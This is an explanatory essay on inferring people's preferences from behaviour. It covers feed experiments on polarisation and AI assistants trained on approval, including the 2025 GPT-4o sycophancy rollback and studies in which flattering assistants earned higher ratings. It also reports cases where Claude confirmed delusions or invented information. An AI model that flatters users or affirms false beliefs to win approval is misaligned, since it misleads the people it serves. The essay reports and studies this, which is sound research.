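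Judging only by what she wanted at the start has the opposite fault, because it prevents the app from helping her change for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed only his initial wants would keep encouraging those patterns.

This rule can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

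Allowing only actions that are acceptable under both sets of wants avoids these harms, but it often rules out everything except leaving the person alone. It also requires defining what counts as leaving her alone, which is difficult for a feed because any order of posts will influence her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and find that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

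Looking less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. If the app counted only the first week and judged it by Maya's wants at the time, it would choose the varied feed, by 2 to −1. But if it judged the week by her wants at the end, it would still choose gossip, by 6 to 2. A short-sighted system may also favour misleading headlines, which gain a click today but lose the reader's trust later. A system that looks further ahead could learn to avoid them.

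The table of rewards alone doesn't determine which standard to use. Suppose the gossip were an Italian course that Maya disliked in the first week and loved in the second. The table would be identical, but many people would now think the app had helped her. The difference may lie in Maya's meta-preferences, which the table leaves out. She could welcome one change and object to the other.

Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about the same choice between earlier and later wants in Margo's case. Her later wants came from an illness, which no one designed to make her easier to satisfy. When a company's product creates the later wants and the company profits from them, those wants are much weaker evidence that the product served its users well.

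### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Field experiments can test whether feeds change people, but most have measured political attitudes rather than tastes in videos. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a political version of the loop, in which people engage with posts that match their views, the feed shows them more such posts, and they become more polarised.

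Of two early experiments that showed people more content from the other political side, one reduced polarisation and the other increased it. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta ran larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, and another changed how much people saw from sources on their own side. Both changed what people saw, but neither had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

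Piccardi and colleagues suspected that these changes were too broad and that the posts' hostility mattered most. They tested this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The platform wasn't involved; the 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

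After three days with no changes, one experiment moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. The other experiment added hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and their emotions from 0 to 100. The 2024 version of the paper reports these effects:

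| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, during use | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, during use | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, during use | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The experiment therefore changed people's attitudes as well as their exposure. The researchers estimate that two points is about as much as American feelings towards the other party change in three years. But the effects on emotions had faded by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, and without a later survey nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. The 95% interval for the +2.11 runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of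 X.

This supports only one step of the loop, that what people see affects how they feel. The evidence on whether ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts is less direct. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An engagement algorithm might therefore spread hostility by showing people more politics. However, the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the feed ranked by engagement.

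In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the platform's own algorithm. In 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Nature Asia reports that there were 4,965 participants. It adds that the earlier experiments with Meta could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers switched it off.

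Switching on X's feed algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. According to a blog post that quotes *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, users who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works.

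A published summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* explains the asymmetry. While people used the algorithmic feed, they started following conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear after they returned to the chronological feed. This may also be why switching off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 seemed to have so little effect.

According to the summary, the algorithm did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. This doesn't contradict the results of Piccardi and colleagues, because they changed the number of hostile posts specifically, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds. The two experiments found changes in different attitudes.

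The finding about follows matters most for learning from records. If an algorithm suggested many of the accounts someone follows, her list of follows partly records what the algorithm showed her, although it looks like a set of deliberate choices and so like better evidence of her preferences than her clicks. A machine that later learned from the list would treat the algorithm's influence as her own preference, even if the algorithm had been off for months.

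None of these experiments tested whether a platform makes people more predictable. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to an algorithm that maximises the next click or to one that maximises clicks over several months, then giving both groups the same shuffled feed. If the long-term group's choices were then easier to predict than the other group's, that would be evidence that the algorithm had changed the people themselves, since both groups would be using the same feed.

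## What AI assistants learn from chats, ratings and screens

An AI assistant writes its own answers, whereas a feed chooses among clips that other people have made. If the assistant learns from people's reactions, those reactions can change what it tells them. Developers have two newer ways to infer from behaviour what people want. They can train a model to predict which answers people approve of and use it to shape the assistant. They can also have a language model read a record of someone's activity and describe in ordinary sentences what it infers about that person.

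### Approval as training data

Developers often turn a language model into an assistant by collecting people's judgements of its answers and training a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. The assistant then produces many answers, the preference model scores each one, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Meta's survey model for Reels also predicts people's judgements, but Meta uses it to choose among existing videos, whereas an assistant learns to write answers that score well.

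The scores are usually calculated with the same Boltzmann rule as the estimates for Maya's ten nights. With β set to 1, a flattering answer that 73% of raters prefer to a blunt one scores 1 point higher. The rule treats the other 27% of raters' choices as noise, even if only those raters checked the facts.

A thumbs-up is a cruder signal, because the person usually sees only one answer and decides for herself whether to rate it. For example, Maya might ask an assistant after midnight whether five hours' sleep is enough, and be told that everyone is different and she knows her own body best. If she gives that answer a thumbs-up, the rating shows that she liked it at that moment, but not whether it was true or whether she would still be glad of it the next morning.

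In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

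A made-up example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins 0.74 to 0.66 if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering one wins 0.72 to 0.68 if approval counts for 40%.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor check because, like the new training signal, it measured approval. In its first statement on the withdrawal, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

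All of this is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, so nobody can tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Conversations that people approve of and may regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether people approve of conversations that could harm them. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

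They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
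| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The person regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | She systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Distorted actions | She hands over some significant decisions | She hands over many decisions across her life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three types, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the person was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable people. Risk was highest in conversations on personal subjects. Moderate or severe potential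 of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

Some transcripts also contained signs that harm had occurred. People had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to the chat with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These conversations had much lower approval than average. But where people had adopted a false belief, approval was above average, and most of them showed no regret. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to avoid the harms that people notice, but it could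 also learn to repeat harms that go unnoticed.

The method itself produces part of this contrast. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just complained to Claude is unlikely to press the thumbs-up. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Some people may also want to leave a decision to someone else, as patients often do with a doctor they trust, and can do so without acting against their values.

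A preference model does not necessarily pass on the bias in the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the samples grew, so the model neither favoured such answers much nor reliably selected against them.

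### Testing flattery by experiment

People who seek reassurance may both get more flattery and give higher ratings, so chat logs can't show that the flattery caused the approval. Experiments can test for this effect because researchers choose which assistant each person gets. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

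People don't necessarily ask AI to flatter them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. Naveed and Fain also gave one language model different instructions and measured how often it answered factual questions accurately when a simulated user kept challenging it. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to flatter strongly.

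Naveed and Fain then assigned each of 398 people to use one version, either to discuss contested policies or to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. Its users' final emails were not detectably better or worse.

A company that chose between these versions by satisfaction ratings would reject the most accurate one. The ratings do not show that people knowingly prefer false answers, because the accuracy test used different questions from the ones people discussed. People may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner instead. More flattery does not always raise approval either, since the flattering versions did no better than the one with no special instructions.

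*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, including a three-week trial of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. Those with a flattering assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

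In another study, 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. The flattering one was the assistant that 54.6% most wanted to keep using, typically because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. Those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. People can therefore choose an assistant because they want company or because they want advice, and a preference model that records only which assistant they chose would not distinguish these reasons.

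### Describing a person in sentences

OpenAI also conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The second route starts with the individual. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a person's screenshots, emails or other records and writes statements about that person, each with a confidence level.

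The process has three main steps. First, a language model reads the latest observations, writes statements about what they suggest, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Second, the system searches for related earlier statements. Third, the model revises those statements in light of the new ones. In the researchers' example, the model has recorded, with a confidence of 6, that a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then infers, also with a confidence of 6, that he sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

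To test whether these confidence levels can be trusted, the researchers asked people to judge statements about themselves. They then scored the confidence levels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. For comparison, the last column gives the score for assigning every statement the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy.

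| Evidence | People | Statements judged accurate | Brier score | Score with one confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their last 200 emails | 18 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Their screens over five days | 5 | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe both results as well calibrated, which seems generous. In the email test, the confidence levels were barely more accurate than calling every statement 76% likely. In the screen test, they were slightly less accurate than calling every statement 50% likely, which would score 0.25, though the margin of error includes that figure. Most of the error came from giving true statements too little confidence, which is safer than giving false ones too much. In the email test, people judged every statement with the top confidence level to be true. The highest confidence levels may therefore be useful, but an app shouldn't treat a confidence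 of 0.6 as a 60% chance.

A statement can also be accurate but uninformative. For example, participants accepted the statement that the person "values their privacy", which is true of most people. Other statements went well beyond the evidence. The system inferred from a participant's food-delivery emails that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. That is plausible, but someone who is ill or has no kitchen could receive the same emails. The system also treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's interests, with fairly high confidence.

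### Inferring life goals with the person's help

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's long-term goals from events on their screens. Their system, Tempo, groups events into actions, actions into activities, and activities into goals. For example, someone might fill in a budget spreadsheet and message her partner about schools. These actions could be part of planning a move, and the move could serve the goal of a stable home for a growing family. But she might do the same things because she no longer feels she belongs where she lives. Sapkota and colleagues accept that more data or a better model can't always settle which goal she has.

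Tempo therefore involves the person twice. Before the recording starts, she answers twelve questions about topics such as her roles, routines, stresses and priorities, but not directly about her goals. Afterwards, she can inspect the evidence for each inferred goal and rewrite, merge, move or delete whatever is wrong. Later inferences have to follow these corrections.

Fourteen people let Tempo record their laptops for a week, then rated goals from three versions of the system without knowing which version had produced them. One was the full version, one lacked their answers to the questions, and one lacked both the answers and the intermediate levels. People rated about 80% of the goals from each version as accurate. The answers made more difference to whether goals reflected their priorities. They thought 87% of goals from the full version did, compared with 73% from the version without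 the answers.

The intermediate levels also helped, even without the answers. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the whole set of goals 0.79 for how well it reflected what mattered to them, compared with 0.07 when the system skipped those levels. So some of the improvement came from organising the record better, without more information from the person.

Most of the mistakes people found were about why they had done something. Tempo interpreted one researcher's messages about research paperwork as an effort to become more visible in the profession. When the researcher deleted that activity, Tempo merged the goal into a broader one about doing reliable research. It also combined unrelated activities because they looked similar or happened at the same time. Other errors came from relying too heavily on the questionnaire, and one participant had to point out, "I am not pivoting to a career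 as a software engineer."

Some people could tell that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what should replace it. One asked for a few alternatives to choose from. This would make correction easier, but if people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them, a list of attractive goals could also give them a goal they didn't have before.

The study included only one editing session, so it can't show whether corrections improve later inferences or whether the goals would last beyond the week. None of the three versions consisted of goals that participants had written themselves, so it is unclear how much a week of screenshots adds to asking people what they are trying to do.

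### Plausible stories

Language models ease some of the earlier difficulties. A model trained on a lot of text about people would not seriously suggest that Maya cares only about stamps, because it has learned many of the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. It can connect her late night with the morning meeting in her calendar and with what she told her friend, and it can also ask her questions.

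But many sensible explanations can fit the same record. A model could write that Maya is protecting an hour for herself after demanding days, or that she is putting off a report she dreads, and either would sound convincing. In the system built by Shaikh and colleagues, the confidence level is a number that the model writes when asked, and it may reflect how natural an explanation sounds more than how many other explanations fit. In the ice cream example, the confidence in distraction rose to its maximum, even though someone planning a party with a colleague would also send them a recipe.

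A better procedure would have the model write several explanations and then ask Maya a question that would distinguish between them, such as whether she would still open the app if the report were finished. Her answer would help only if she didn't accept an explanation just because she liked it. Several people in the life-goals study accepted goals without checking the evidence because the goals felt validating. A related tendency is the Barnum effect, in which people take vague descriptions to be uniquely true of themselves.

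Combining the two routes could make this worse. If a company trained such a system on users' approval of its descriptions, Maya would probably prefer "Maya is a curious person who loves craftsmanship" to "Maya is avoiding her report". The system would learn to describe people as they like to see themselves, and it would base its later inferences on those flattering descriptions.

Watching people can also change how they behave. During the life-goals study, one participant worked harder than usual, another resisted distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. This made their records less typical, but perhaps better evidence of how they wanted to behave.

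### What people agree to

Patient preference predictors raise the question of consent because the patient can no longer give it. Maya can agree to have a system read her screen, but that doesn't mean she agrees to every inference it makes about her. Shaikh and colleagues' system correctly inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job. Another said they would hide statements about their abilities, even true ones. A set of inferred goals can also reveal more than any single screenshot, so Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting it as carefully as a password.

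Shaikh and colleagues added an automatic check that tries to exclude information the person wouldn't expect the system to keep. It infers those expectations from how she has shared information before. In the email test, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. In the screen test, the check let the system keep sensitive information because a participant had discussed the subject with others. This is the problem of revealed preference again, since telling a friend about an illness doesn't show that someone wants software to record it.

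The record also includes other people. One participant was surprised that the system named their friends. Maya can consent for herself, but the friend she told about her bedtime has not consented. Removing the friend's messages would protect the friend, but it might also remove the question Maya was answering, which is the best clue to what she meant.

Privacy also limits how well anyone can check these inferences. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately to protect users, so they couldn't see whether someone who was pleased with an answer regretted it a week later. Following the same people for months would provide much better evidence, but many people would refuse to share such a long personal record, and those who agree may be unusual. One participant told Shaikh and colleagues, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

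Two of the five participants in the screen test occasionally forgot about the recording, though they had agreed to it, and one person in the life-goals study asked about the privacy protections only when it was over. Two of the five also wanted to keep using the system, despite initial worries about privacy. Continued use doesn't prove consent, because someone who has forgotten that a program is running hasn't chosen to keep it on. Regular reminders with an easy way to stop would give better evidence of what people want.
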